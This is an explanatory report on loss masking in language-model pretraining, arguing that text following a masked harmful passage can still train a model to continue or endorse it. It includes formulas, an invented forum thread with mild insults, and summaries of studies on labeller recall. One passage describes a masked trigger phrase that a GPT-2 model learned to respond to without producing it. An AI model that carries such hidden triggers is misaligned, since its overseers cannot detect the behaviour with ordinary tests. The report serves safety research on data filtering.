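# How Text After a Masked Harmful Passage Can Teach a Language Model to Continue It

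## What does it mean to mask a harmful passage, and what goes wrong after it?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one mostly through pretraining, a first stage in which the model reads a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict what comes next. Web text contains insults, threats and instructions for doing harm, and loss masking is one way developers can handle them. The model still reads a masked passage but is not trained to predict it. It is still trained to predict the ordinary text after the passage, and some of that text continues where the passage stopped, so the model can learn to continue harmful passages too.

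### Prediction and loss

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it has the tokens so far, its context, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next: about 0.7 if that probability was a half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. For a document of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the losses add up to

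$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before position $i$. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, in whatever direction lowers this sum.

Each token enters the sum in two ways, which *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls its roles. In its target role, the model has to predict the token, and the loss at that position measures how well it did. In its context role, the token is part of the input the model uses to predict later tokens, so this role affects only the losses of those later tokens. Ordinary training always combines the two roles, while a loss mask removes the target role and keeps the context role.

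### The loss mask

The definition comes from Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. Every token $x_i$ in a document carries a label $l_i$, which is 1 if the token is harmful and 0 if it is not. A classifier, the labeller, supplies the labels, usually for a whole sentence or span at once. Where the label is 1, the loss is zero:

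$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} (1 - l_i)\, \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Masking changes nothing else. Attention, the part of the model that draws on earlier tokens, still has full access to the harmful ones. In the formula, a masked token no longer appears to the left of the vertical bar but still appears to the right. A masked span is a run of tokens with label 1, and the following tokens are the unmasked tokens after it in the same document.

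The word "mask" has other uses in this field. BERT, an older kind of language model, learns by guessing hidden words. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them, and asks the model to fill them in. With a loss mask, the model can still read the masked tokens but isn't trained to predict them.

In fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, developers commonly mask the user's message and compute the loss only on the assistant's reply. The masked message still affects what the model learns from the reply. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, where they trained models to rewrite emails that ended in a secret four-digit code. The code was always in the reply and counted toward the loss. When the user's message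 also contained the code, the models learned to copy it from there and failed to recall it without that help, even after many repetitions. When the message left the code out, they could learn to recall it reliably.

### From efficiency to safety

Selective losses had other uses before they were applied to safety. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, used one to save computation. Their model, Rho-1, reads the full text but trains only on the tokens it still has most to learn from, which they found by comparing its loss with that of a reference model trained on high-quality text. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, dropped a fixed pseudo-random fraction of tokens from the loss, for instance a quarter, to stop models from reproducing their training data. After 100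 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles, a normally trained model could reproduce 84 of them word for word, while the goldfish model could reproduce none. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model with 70 billion parameters whose developers used the goldfish method to pretrain it on 15 trillion tokens.

Wang and colleagues then used masking for safety in 2025, applying it to toxic forum posts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used masks to keep a model from learning a whole field, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for something like weapons research. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) masks a single marker token so that the model responds to the marker without learning to write it.

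### Why developers keep the passage at all

Deleting harmful text is simpler than masking it and remains common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automated filters that detect, remove or redact unwanted content, including sexual material and personal data, before pretraining. Deleting a whole document also loses its harmless sentences. Deleting only the harmful passage keeps those sentences, but the text after it then responds to something missing. A variant called removal puts a placeholder token where the passage was. A loss mask leaves the whole document intact.

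The larger reason is that a model has to recognize abuse to moderate a forum or turn down an abusive request. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), researchers pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on copies of a web corpus, each with a different amount of toxic text filtered out. The models trained on the most heavily filtered copies wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity. The models best at identifying it were trained on a copy from which the filter had removed the *least* toxic documents.

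Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, ran a better-controlled version of the test. They held the amount of clean text constant and added growing shares of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, so that a loss of good data could not explain the outcome. As the share rose, detection of toxicity improved steadily, but toxic output also increased. On a standard set of prompts, the model's completions had an average toxicity of 31 out of 100 with clean data and 46 when a tenth of the data was toxic. This increase is expected, because a model that minimises its loss on toxic documents will learn some of the structure of toxic language "by design of the objective", in the words of *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021).

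The model trained with the toxic data was also easier to correct. When Li and colleagues added an instruction to be respectful before the prompts, its score fell to 25, while the clean model stayed at 31. This slightly complicates the case for masking, since it suggests that some developers could train on toxic text normally and correct the model afterwards. But the correction has to last, and anyone who obtains the model itself may be able to undo it.

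The argument from recognition is weaker for dangerous knowledge than for abusive language, and the evidence is divided. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) found that models that still knew more hazardous biology refused hazardous biology questions more selectively, with fewer refusals of harmless questions, though the correlation was moderate (0.54 over 24 runs). Rathi and Radford found that a model whose pretraining had hidden medical text learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model, though with masking alone it did slightly worse than the unfiltered model. Their explanation is that a model can easily distinguish a subject it has never trained on from one it has. This doesn't apply to abuse, which consists mostly of ordinary words that also appear in the rest of the training text, so the case for some exposure to toxic text is fairly solid.

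Masking is meant to let a model learn from a harmful passage without learning to write one. The passage remains as context, from which the model can learn what abuse looks like, but is no longer a training target. Wang and colleagues report that this worked in their experiments with a one-billion-parameter model. However, the mask covers only the passage itself, so the model is still trained to predict the text that follows it in the thread.

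### An example thread

Take an invented thread from a local forum. The labeller scores each sentence separately and masks the insulting ones.

| No. | Sentence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has anyone tried the café by the station? | on |
| 2 | The owner brought me cold soup on Tuesday. | on |
| 3 | What a stupid, useless man. | off (masked) |
| 4 | People like him are trash. | off (masked) |
| 5 | Exactly, and his brother is just the same. | on |
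| 6 | The bakery next door does a decent soup. | on |

The problem is sentence 5, which contains no abusive word, so a labeller that sees it alone has little reason to flag it. It would be a compliment if sentences 3 and 4 had praised the owner, but in this thread it endorses two insults and extends them to a second person. This makes it a harmful continuation, which is text that carries on, elaborates or endorses harmful content already in the context.

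The mask does what it should for sentences 3 and 4. The model gets no training in moving from cold soup to an insult, nor in following the first insult with the second. But the loss on sentence 5 is still there, and it is

$$-\log p(\text{sentence 5} \mid \text{sentences 1 to 4})$$

with both insults to the right of the bar. Training lowers this number by making sentence 5 more probable *after those insults*. The model can do that only in so far as it learns something about what people write in such a place, and in this thread they agree and name another target. Sentence 6 pulls the other way, since it teaches the model that a thread may simply return to soup. A reply such as "That's unfair, he was on his own that day" would pull harder still. Which lesson wins depends on what usually follows masked spans in the training data, and on how much of it the labeller catches.

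A loss mask removes the direct training to produce the masked tokens, but the model is still trained to produce the tokens that follow, given the masked ones. Wherever those later tokens are a harmful continuation, the objective rewards the model for continuing harm.

The goldfish loss avoids this difficulty, although its formula is almost identical. It limits recitation because the model has to predict each dropped token, usually gets it wrong, and then diverges from the original text before reciting much more. This works only if the model has to generate the missing text itself. With a harmful passage, a user can paste sentences 3 and 4 into the prompt, which gives the model the same context in which it was trained to write sentence 5.

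### Starting, continuing and recognising

A mask may affect three abilities differently. A model can start harmful content, either with no prompt or after a neutral one. It can continue harmful content that is already in front of it. It can also recognise such content, for example by sorting toxic comments from civil ones. Masking aims to prevent starting and preserve recognition, but this report is about continuing.

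Researchers have long been able to measure separately how readily a model starts toxic text and how readily it continues it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test, measures a model's toxic output with no prompt, after non-toxic prompts and after toxic prompts. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, a model trained on the full Pile, a large public text collection, had a toxic-generation score of 88.9 after toxic prompts and 45.4 after non-toxic ones. When the researchers left out the Pile's social-media text, the score after toxic prompts fell to 85.4 and the score after non-toxic prompts rose to 47.2. These changes are too small to support strong conclusions, but they went in opposite directions, which an average over both kinds of prompt would have hidden.

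The high figure after toxic prompts also shows that models trained without masking continue harmful text too. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, notes that models given faulty code tend to complete it with more faulty code. A model that had never read a masked insult might therefore still go along with an insult in its prompt. The important questions are how often the model writes harmful text when the context already contains some, which is called its conditional harmfulness, and how much of this comes from training on the text after masked spans.

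## Why can the text after a masked passage teach a model to continue it?

A loss mask leaves in place every term of the training loss that rewards the model for predicting unmasked text after a harmful passage. How much harm the model can learn from these terms depends on what that text contains, and the mathematics gives a fairly exact answer for an idealised model.

### What the mask leaves in the loss

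Giving a token zero weight removes its term from the loss, so the masked loss sums over unmasked positions only. Each remaining term still trains the model's probability of a token given everything before it, including any masked tokens.

Now split a document into a harmless opening $a$, a masked span $h$ and the following text $f$. The probability of the whole document is a product of three factors, so the ordinary loss is a sum of three parts:

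$$-\log p(a, h, f) = -\log p(a) \;-\; \log p(h \mid a) \;-\; \log p(f \mid a, h)$$

The mask removes the middle part of the loss, the part that trains the model to move from harmless text into harmful text. The last part trains the model to continue from there, and for a given set of parameters, its value and gradient are the same with or without the mask. If the developer averages the loss over the unmasked tokens instead of summing it, each remaining token counts for slightly more because there are fewer of them.

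### How the gradient reaches the masked tokens

Training changes how the model represents the masked tokens, in whatever way helps it predict the text that follows.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates that list layer by layer. In every layer, attention compares a token with each earlier token, gives each earlier token a weight, and uses those weights to add a mixture of their contents to the token's hidden state. The model uses a token's final hidden state to compute the probabilities for the next token.

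Training then works backwards from the losses. For every number inside the model, the gradient of a loss shows whether a small increase or decrease would lower that loss. The gradient of the loss on a token after the masked passage travels back through the layers, and in each layer attention carries some of it to the states of earlier positions, including masked ones. From those states it reaches the parameters that computed them.

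Liu, Wu and Du (2026), in *AlphaToken*, a method for choosing which tokens to train on during fine-tuning, write out both routes by which a token $x_t$ affects training:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_t^{\text{tot}} = \nabla_\theta \ell_t + \sum_{k > t} \sum_{l} \frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial h_k^{l}}\, \frac{\partial h_k^{l}}{\partial h_t^{l-1}}\, \frac{\partial h_t^{l-1}}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the loss at position $k$, $h_t^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The first term represents the token's target role, and masking the token sets this term to zero. The double sum represents its context role. Each term in the sum depends on the loss on a later token, so it disappears only if that later token is also masked.

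Liu and colleagues also approximate the main route through attention as a gradient from a later token to an earlier one that is proportional to the attention weight between them. If the model attends heavily to the insults in the café thread when it predicts "his brother is just the same", a large share of the gradient from that prediction reaches the insults. Little gradient probably reaches them from a sentence about soup.

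The last token of a masked span has an even more direct connection to the text that follows. Its final state produces the prediction for the first token after the span, so the gradient from that prediction reaches the state without passing through attention.

As Wang and colleagues point out, training therefore optimises the hidden state of a masked token only to help predict later unmasked tokens. They rely on this to teach the model to recognise abuse. Their reasoning is sound, because representing an insult as hostile and keeping track of its target helps the model predict what people write after it. But the loss rewards that representation only because it improves the prediction of the later text. If that text agrees with the insult, the same loss terms that teach the model to recognise abuse also teach it to agree with abuse. A developer can't keep the part of the gradient that teaches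 recognition and discard the part that teaches agreement, but can change which following tokens supply the gradient.

### What an unconstrained model learns

If a model can set its probabilities separately for every context and has unlimited data, the loss determines what it learns to predict after a context $c$.

Let $p(y \mid c)$ be the probability that the real text continues with token $y$, and let $w(c, y)$ be the chance that this token goes unmasked. It is a chance, and not simply 0 or 1, because the labeller usually judges a whole sentence, and the same first word can open a sentence that it masks or one that it leaves alone. If the model gives $y$ the probability $q(y \mid c)$, its average loss at this point is

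$$-\sum_y p(y \mid c)\, w(c, y) \log q(y \mid c)$$

The products $p\,w$ do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z(c) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid c)\, w(c, y')$, turns them into a proper distribution $r(y \mid c)$, and the average loss becomes

$$Z(c)\,\big[\,H(r) + D(r \,\|\, q)\,\big]$$

$H(r)$, the entropy of $r$, does not depend on the model. $D(r \,\|\, q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from $r$ and is zero only when they are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches $r$ exactly:

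$$q(y \mid c) = \frac{p(y \mid c)\, w(c, y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid c)\, w(c, y')}$$

The same result holds wherever training gives examples unequal weights. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) applies it to methods that pick fine-tuning examples, and concludes that two methods that keep different examples from the same pool have different target behaviours. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) applies it to robot training data from mixed sources.

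In words, the model learns the text that follows as if nobody had ever written the masked continuations. This also holds for whole sentences if the labeller masks or keeps each sentence as a unit, because multiplying the formulas for a sentence's tokens gives the same expression, with $y$ standing for the sentence.

Real models share their parameters across all contexts and train on limited data, so training pushes them toward the result the formula gives, but they may not reach it.

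### A worked example

Suppose someone has just posted a masked insult in each of 100 threads. The next sentence is harmful in 70 of them and harmless in 30, and the labeller never masks a harmless sentence.

With a recall of 90%, the labeller masks 63 of the 70 harmful sentences and misses 7. The loss then covers 37 sentences, 7 of them harmful, so the model learns to continue harmfully about 19% of the time. With a recall of 40%, the labeller misses 42 harmful sentences. The loss then covers 72 sentences, and the learned rate is about 58%.

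| Recall on the next sentence | Harmful sentences left in the loss | Harmless sentences left in the loss | Learned rate of harmful continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 40% | 42 | 30 | 58% |
| 90% | 7 | 30 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.7 | 30 | 2% |
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 0% |

Raising recall from 0 to 40% lowers the learned rate by only 12 points, because masking harmful sentences also reduces the total number of unmasked sentences. The effect is simpler to describe in odds, the ratio of harmful to harmless sentences. A recall of $R$ multiplies the odds by $1 - R$, and if the labeller also masks a share $F$ of the harmless sentences, the factor becomes $(1-R)/(1-F)$. At 90% recall, the learned rate is 19% if the labeller masks no harmless replies and 23% if it wrongly masks a fifth of them, perhaps because they quote the insult to object to it. A labeller that masks sentences at random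 leaves the learned rate unchanged, because $R = F$.

With a perfect labeller, the model would learn only from harmless continuations, so it would learn to answer insults the way harmless repliers do. Masking therefore does not teach harm by itself, and the failure depends on what the labeller misses. Recall on the sentences *after* masked spans matters more than overall recall, because a labeller could catch 90% of all harmful text and still miss most replies like the one about the brother.

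How often people in the forum reply to insults with harmful text matters as much as the labeller's recall. If only 30% of those replies were harmful, 40% recall would give a learned rate of about 20%, close to the rate with 90% recall in the more hostile forum.

These rates are for a single sentence. If a model had a 19% chance of continuing harmfully at each sentence, independent of what it had already written, a five-sentence reply would contain at least one harmful sentence about 65% of the time.

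Even poor masking compares well with ordinary training, which in this example would teach the full 70%. That is the right comparison for a developer who has already decided to train on the threads. A developer who might leave them out needs to know how a model would behave if it were never trained on them, which the formula doesn't predict.

### When every continuation is masked

Some threads turn abusive and stay that way to the end. If the labeller catches all the abuse, no unmasked text follows the first insult, so $Z(c)$ is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The loss doesn't constrain the model's predictions in such a context. The model still gives some probability to every token there, but those probabilities depend on how it generalises from training on other contexts.

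The model may carry over the calm replies it learned from similar threads, or it may continue the abuse, because it has learned from almost every ordinary document that text tends to keep its subject and tone.

A weaker version of the problem affects contexts where the labeller masks most of what follows. In the example with 90% recall, the labeller masks 63 of the 100 next sentences, so the model gets about a third of the usual training in those contexts and its predictions there depend more on what it learned elsewhere.

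Masking had very different results in two experiments with harmless text. In *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a company's emails, 100 of which had an added signature with an invented address and telephone number. When prompted with the beginning of the signature, a normally trained model completed it every time, while a model trained with the signature masked never did. The masked tokens contributed no loss, and the model could not have learned an invented telephone number from any other text.

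Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, found nearly the opposite. They fine-tuned five models on questions and answers, varying the weight of each in the loss. In some runs the answers had zero weight, so the models trained only on the questions. In many cases, though not all, these models still followed instructions better than before. They got better at answering even though this fine-tuning never trained them to write answers, presumably because pretraining had already taught them most of what they needed.

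Abuse seems closer to the second case, since a model can build an insult from ordinary words without having trained on that insult. Perfect labelling would therefore remove the direct reward for harmful continuations, but the model might still produce one.

### Instruction tuning works the same way

Developers who mask the user's messages when turning a pretrained model into an assistant rely on the model learning from the text after the mask. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an early comparison of open instruction datasets, uses the masked loss with different labels. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, this is the most common loss for instruction tuning.

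The user's message corresponds to the masked passage, and the reply corresponds to the text after it. These assistants learn to answer the user's question, so a masked passage can still influence what a model learns to write next. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model to sort bank customers' queries by what the customer wanted, with the loss on the response only. Its accuracy on new queries rose from 56% to between 91% and 94%, depending on the run.

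A model can also learn something quite general from masked context. The same researchers gave a different code to the models that had learned to copy one from the user's message. The banking model copied the new code every time, and a second model, which read its codes from screenshots, did so 91% of the time. Both had learned to use whatever code appeared in the context rather than recite one from training.

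If abuse behaves similarly, a model trained on the café thread could learn something like "agree, then name another target" and apply it to insults it has never read. This is an inference from codes and bank queries, and web forums differ from instruction tuning. Developers select the replies used in instruction tuning, and nearly every example pairs a question with an answer. Forum replies are whatever people wrote, and only some of them continue the insult. The comparison shows that masking a passage does not stop a model from learning to continue it from the text that follows, but how much harm the model learns depends on the replies.

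### A masked trigger and what it leaves behind

In a second experiment, Kosireddy and Lucas tested starting a passage separately from continuing it. They inserted a meaningless three-word phrase at a random point in 100 emails and ended each email with a sentence announcing a watermark. The phrase was meant as a secret trigger that a model's owner could use to prove ownership. They trained one version of GPT-2 on all the text, and another with the trigger phrase masked from the loss but the watermark sentence left in. They then sampled 100 texts from each model in each test.

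| Test | Without the mask | With the trigger masked |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the trigger after an empty prompt | 6% | 0% |
| Model writes the watermark after the trigger | 75% | 89% |

The masked model never produced the trigger on its own, yet it responded to the trigger at least as reliably as the other model. The decomposition of the loss predicts this pattern. Kosireddy and Lucas suggest that the higher figure with the mask may be an artefact of their settings and small samples, and it should be given little weight. The experiment is also an extreme case because the same sentence followed the trigger in all 100 emails, whereas replies to real insults vary. But if the trigger were an insult and the watermark an endorsement, a test with empty prompts would reveal no problem in the masked model.

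In a 2026 follow-up, *Loss masking under the hood*, Kosireddy and Lucas found that the model's hidden states still encode the identity of the masked text, according to Yuan and colleagues' summary. This is expected from the gradient path, because later predictions can use a masked phrase only if the hidden states at its positions carry information about it.

It is less clear whether masked text can leak into what a model writes. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied personal data that appeared only in a model's inputs, never in its training targets. For one task, models learned to write follow-up plans from German hospital reports that contained people's names. The researchers then gave each model the text just before a name and the name's first letter, and let it continue. A one-billion-parameter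 model completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 after it, but each count included only 15 different names. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the count fell from 83 to 48.

Setting a token's loss to zero does not prevent its probability from changing. The model uses largely the same parameters to read names as to write them, and training on later text changes those parameters. The probability rose in some models and fell in others, so this effect is weaker than the learning of the following text.

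### Masked mistakes followed by corrections

Nothing in the mechanism is specific to harm. If the text after a masked span retracts it, the model should learn to retract.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this on school mathematics in *Physics of Language Models*. They pretrained models on program-generated word problems with step-by-step solutions, and inserted wrong steps into the solutions. A marker meaning "go back" followed each wrong step, and the solution then resumed until it reached the correct step. At the highest setting, the program inserted a mistake at the start of a step with probability one half, and could insert another after it. Some models trained on every token, while others trained with the mistakes masked.

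Models trained on flawless solutions averaged 91.8% accuracy across all the tests. Including the mistakes and corrections raised accuracy to 97.5% without the mask and 97.7% with it. Ye and colleagues concluded that masking the mistakes was unnecessary. However, models trained at the highest setting without a mask made and retracted two to four mistakes per problem, and the mask reduced that number.

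The mask thus made the models less likely to start a mistake, but it didn't change how much they benefited from learning from corrections. In the café thread, a reply defending the owner would serve as the correction. Web text is much less consistent than the mathematics data, where every mistake was followed by an unmistakable marker and then a retraction. On a forum, people may object to one insult and applaud the next.

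### Noise in one role at a time

Yuan and colleagues made the most direct measurement of where a mask acts, in pretraining. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in ordinary training text with wrong ones. They stored the text the model reads separately from the text it has to predict, so they could put the same wrong tokens into either copy or both. Later they added two remedies, a loss mask and a flag.

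| Condition | What the model reads at a replaced position | What it has to predict there |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | original token | original token |
| Target only | original token | wrong token |
| Context only | wrong token | original token |
| Both roles | wrong token | wrong token |
| Both roles, loss mask | wrong token | nothing |
| Both roles, flag | wrong token with a mark | wrong token |

The researchers used two kinds of wrong token. Random tokens came from anywhere in the vocabulary, while predictable tokens were ones that a small language model rated as plausible after the preceding text. The predictable tokens were much easier for a cleanly trained model to predict, with an average loss of 6.6, compared with 17.4 for the random tokens and 4.0 for the original ones.

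For the main comparison, the researchers trained GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) from scratch on 9 billion tokens of web text. They repeated it with SmolLM2 models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on 1 to 10 billion tokens, and with already pretrained Qwen3 models, which they trained on about another billion tokens. They measured damage as the increase in the model's loss on unseen clean text, compared with clean training.

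When the wrong tokens served as both targets and context, as in ordinary training, random and predictable ones did similar damage. When the roles were separated, predictable tokens did less damage than random ones as targets but more as context. This held in all three model families and for every random seed tried. At a replacement rate of 10%, the difference was 0.06 to 0.09 for targets and 0.04 to 0.07 for context. At 3%, the differences were smaller but in the same direction.

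A token's own loss is therefore a poor guide to its effect as context. Yuan and colleagues traced that effect to the text that follows. They tested replacements with all four combinations of good or bad fit to the preceding and following text. A better fit to the preceding text always reduced the damage in the target role. In the context role, it helped slightly if the replacement also fitted the following text, and hurt if it didn't. Passages written by a language model showed the same pattern on a larger scale. The next word of the original human text was harder to predict after 32 generated tokens than after 32 random ones, because the generated passage read fluently but led toward a different continuation.

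The researchers then tested the loss mask under ideal conditions. They used predictable tokens and gave the training program the exact positions of the wrong ones, so labelling errors could not affect the result. The mask recovered none of the damage. On GPT-2, the masked model was slightly worse than the unmasked one (a recovery of −13%), and on SmolLM2 the two were about equal (−0.3%). The model no longer had to predict the wrong tokens, but they were still in its context when it predicted the tokens that followed.

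The flag instead used the same knowledge to change the model's input. It kept every token and every loss, but added a learned mark to the input at each wrong position. The model predicts each token before reading it, so the mark could affect only later predictions. During testing, every token carried the mark for reliable text. The flag recovered 39% of the damage on GPT-2 and 41% on SmolLM2, whereas flags at random positions recovered none. In the formula, a flag becomes part of the context $c$, so the model can learn one distribution for text after flagged tokens and another for text after unflagged ones.

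These experiments have limited bearing on harmful text because their wrong tokens were noise. A wrong word has no real connection with the sentence after it, so a model that learns one learns something false and predicts clean text worse. But "Exactly, and his brother is just the same" really did follow the insults, so a model that learns this connection learns something true about the forum and predicts forum text better. The damage that Yuan and colleagues measured is therefore not harmfulness. Their study establishes that a loss mask acts only on the target role, even when every label is correct, but it doesn't establish that a model learns harm through the context role.

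## Which harmful continuations does the labelling miss?

The labeller's recall is probably lower on harmful replies to insults than it is overall. That recall largely determines what the model learns from these replies. The person who posts the first insult in a thread has to spell it out, but the next person can simply agree, and a labeller that relies on hostile words would miss that reply.

### Harm that depends on the sentence before

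"Exactly, and they all do it" is harmless after a remark about cats sleeping all day, but hostile after an insult to a group of people. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to mark whether each comment in 2,000 Reddit threads was offensive and whether it agreed with earlier comments. The workers judged 90.7% of the replies that agreed with an offensive comment to be offensive too.

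Filtering by hostile words doesn't remove this kind of agreement. The developers of DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads, had discarded threads that contained offensive phrases. Baheti and colleagues had it reply to their 2,000 threads. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained an entry from a list of 378 crude words and phrases, compared with 66% of Reddit users' offensive replies. Yet DialoGPT was almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a harmless one.

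Pronouns cause a similar problem. In "his brother is just the same", "his" refers to a man described only in the masked sentences. Some labellers are also less likely to flag hostility about an absent person than hostility toward the reader. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) replaced "you" with "they" or "them" in 1,000 news comments that human raters had called toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model they used as a labeller, flagged 74% of the original comments and 65% of the edited ones. However, the human raters judged only the original wording, and some of the edited comments may really be milder.

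A reply can also restate an insult without using any of its words, as in "What you said about him goes for the whole street." A labeller is more likely to catch a reply that quotes the insult in full, but missing one does more damage. The quoted words are left unmasked, so the model is trained to predict the same words that were masked in the original passage. It can lower its loss by copying them from the context, as Schwarzschild and colleagues' models did with secret codes.

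In technical text, the labelling can miss instructions that use ordinary words. "Repeat on the other side after ten minutes" could come from a stretching routine, a recipe or a medical procedure, and only the earlier text shows which. Rathi and Radford give the example "insert the catheter", which describes a medical act even though only "catheter" is a medical word.

Labels can leave gaps inside a harmful sentence. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that stops a chatbot partway through a harmful answer. To train it, they labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives of each harmful sentence as harmful and left out function words such as prepositions. In harmful answers to harmful prompts, 46% of the sentences were harmful, but only 33% of the words carried the label. These labels suit a monitor, which needs only a few clear signals, but they would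 work badly as a loss mask because the model would still train on the function words in harmful sentences.

### How often context changes the judgement

Human raters can show how much a labeller would miss by reading each comment alone, even if its judgement were otherwise perfect. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group read only the comment. The other also read the discussion's title and the comment being answered. The groups disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. The group that saw the context labelled nine of these toxic, and the group that didn't see it labelled the other four toxic.

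A change of 5% is large relative to the number of toxic comments, which were rare. The group with context labelled 16 comments toxic, and the group without context had labelled nine of those 16 non-toxic. If the labels given with context are correct, reading comments alone gave a recall of only 44%. This figure is rough because each group had only three raters per comment, and raters also disagree for reasons unrelated to context. In a larger comparison, where each group labelled a separate set of 10,000 comments, the toxic share was 0.6% without context and 1.5% with it. One example from the study of a comment that is hard to judge alone is "Great argument!", a reply to someone who had just called another person stupid.

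Later studies found that context more often makes a comment look *less* toxic. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) compared earlier ratings of 10,000 news comments alone with ratings from new raters who also saw each comment's parent. With the parent shown, the share of raters who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. For "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale", it rose from 37% to 80%. The yes-or-no label changed for 5.3% of comments.

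In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) reanalysed tweets that annotators had labelled twice, first without context and then with up to five earlier tweets. The label changed for 1,070 tweets (12%), and 81% of those changes were from toxic to non-toxic. Many of these tweets used swear words for emphasis in friendly or neutral conversations. In a sample of the changes, tweets relabelled as toxic most often had a negative context (42%). One of the researchers read all 1,070 cases and judged that context had been needed in only 55% of them. The rest were annotators' mistakes or tweets too unclear to judge.

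A labeller that reads sentences alone therefore masks harmless swearing, which wastes some training text, and leaves hostile agreement unmasked, which keeps harmful continuations in the loss. The first error seems to be more common across all comments. But only replies to abuse matter for learned continuation, and we can infer little about them from an average over all comments, because most comments reply to something civil.

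### What the labeller reads

| The labeller reads | What it can catch in principle | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone | Insults with hostile words of their own | Agreement, pronouns, ordinary-looking steps |
| The sentence and the text before it | Agreement and pronouns as well | Sentences that only later text makes harmful |
| The text on both sides | All of these | Anything its own training labels left out |

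Later text can matter because a sentence such as "Here's what you'll need" may introduce either a cake recipe or something dangerous. Li, Sheng and colleagues' monitor can't use the later text, because it has to act while the chatbot is still writing. A developer preparing training data already has the whole document, so cost is the only reason to use less of it.

A labeller given more context may not use it well. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of adding the parent comment to a toxicity classifier and found no evidence that any of them helped. They suspected that their data contained too few comments for which context mattered. Xenos and colleagues found that adding the parent did reduce the errors of Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, on comments whose ratings had clearly changed with context. But with or without the parent, its errors were larger on comments that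 were more sensitive to context. They thought this was probably because Perspective learned from raters who had read each comment alone.

Baheti and colleagues compared a classifier that read each comment alone with one that also read the earlier thread. They used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall. On replies, the classifier with the thread scored higher (0.67 against 0.61), but most of this advantage probably came from its earlier training on Reddit rather than from the context. The gap was larger on the first comments of threads (0.74 against 0.60), where there was no earlier text to read. Both classifiers were poor at detecting agreement, with a best F1 score of 0.46 on pairs of neighbouring comments.

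Yue and Vance measured recall separately for replies to toxic comments and replies to civil ones. Given only the reply, Haiku flagged 68% of the toxic replies to toxic comments and 65% of the toxic replies to civil ones. Given the parent comment as well, it flagged 69% after toxic comments and 73% after civil ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, flagged 17% and 27% when given both. These models seem to treat a toxic reply as milder when it appears next to another toxic comment.

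These results count against the idea that recall always falls after abuse, but they leave out replies that are harmful only in context, which matter most here. The raters who supplied the correct answers had read each comment alone, so they rated a reply like "Great argument!" as harmless, and a labeller that did the same was not counted as missing it. Recall after abuse may be about normal for replies that are toxic on their own, and the expected drop comes from the ones that depend on context.

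Training a model on replies that a classifier rates safe can even make it agree more with offensive comments. Baheti and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT on replies that their best classifier, which took the preceding thread as input, had confidently rated safe. They then tested the fine-tuned model on 500 threads that ended in an offensive comment.

| Training | Offensive replies | Replies that agree |
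|---|---|---|
| Original DialoGPT | 29.6% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuned on safe replies | 16.0% | 18.4% |
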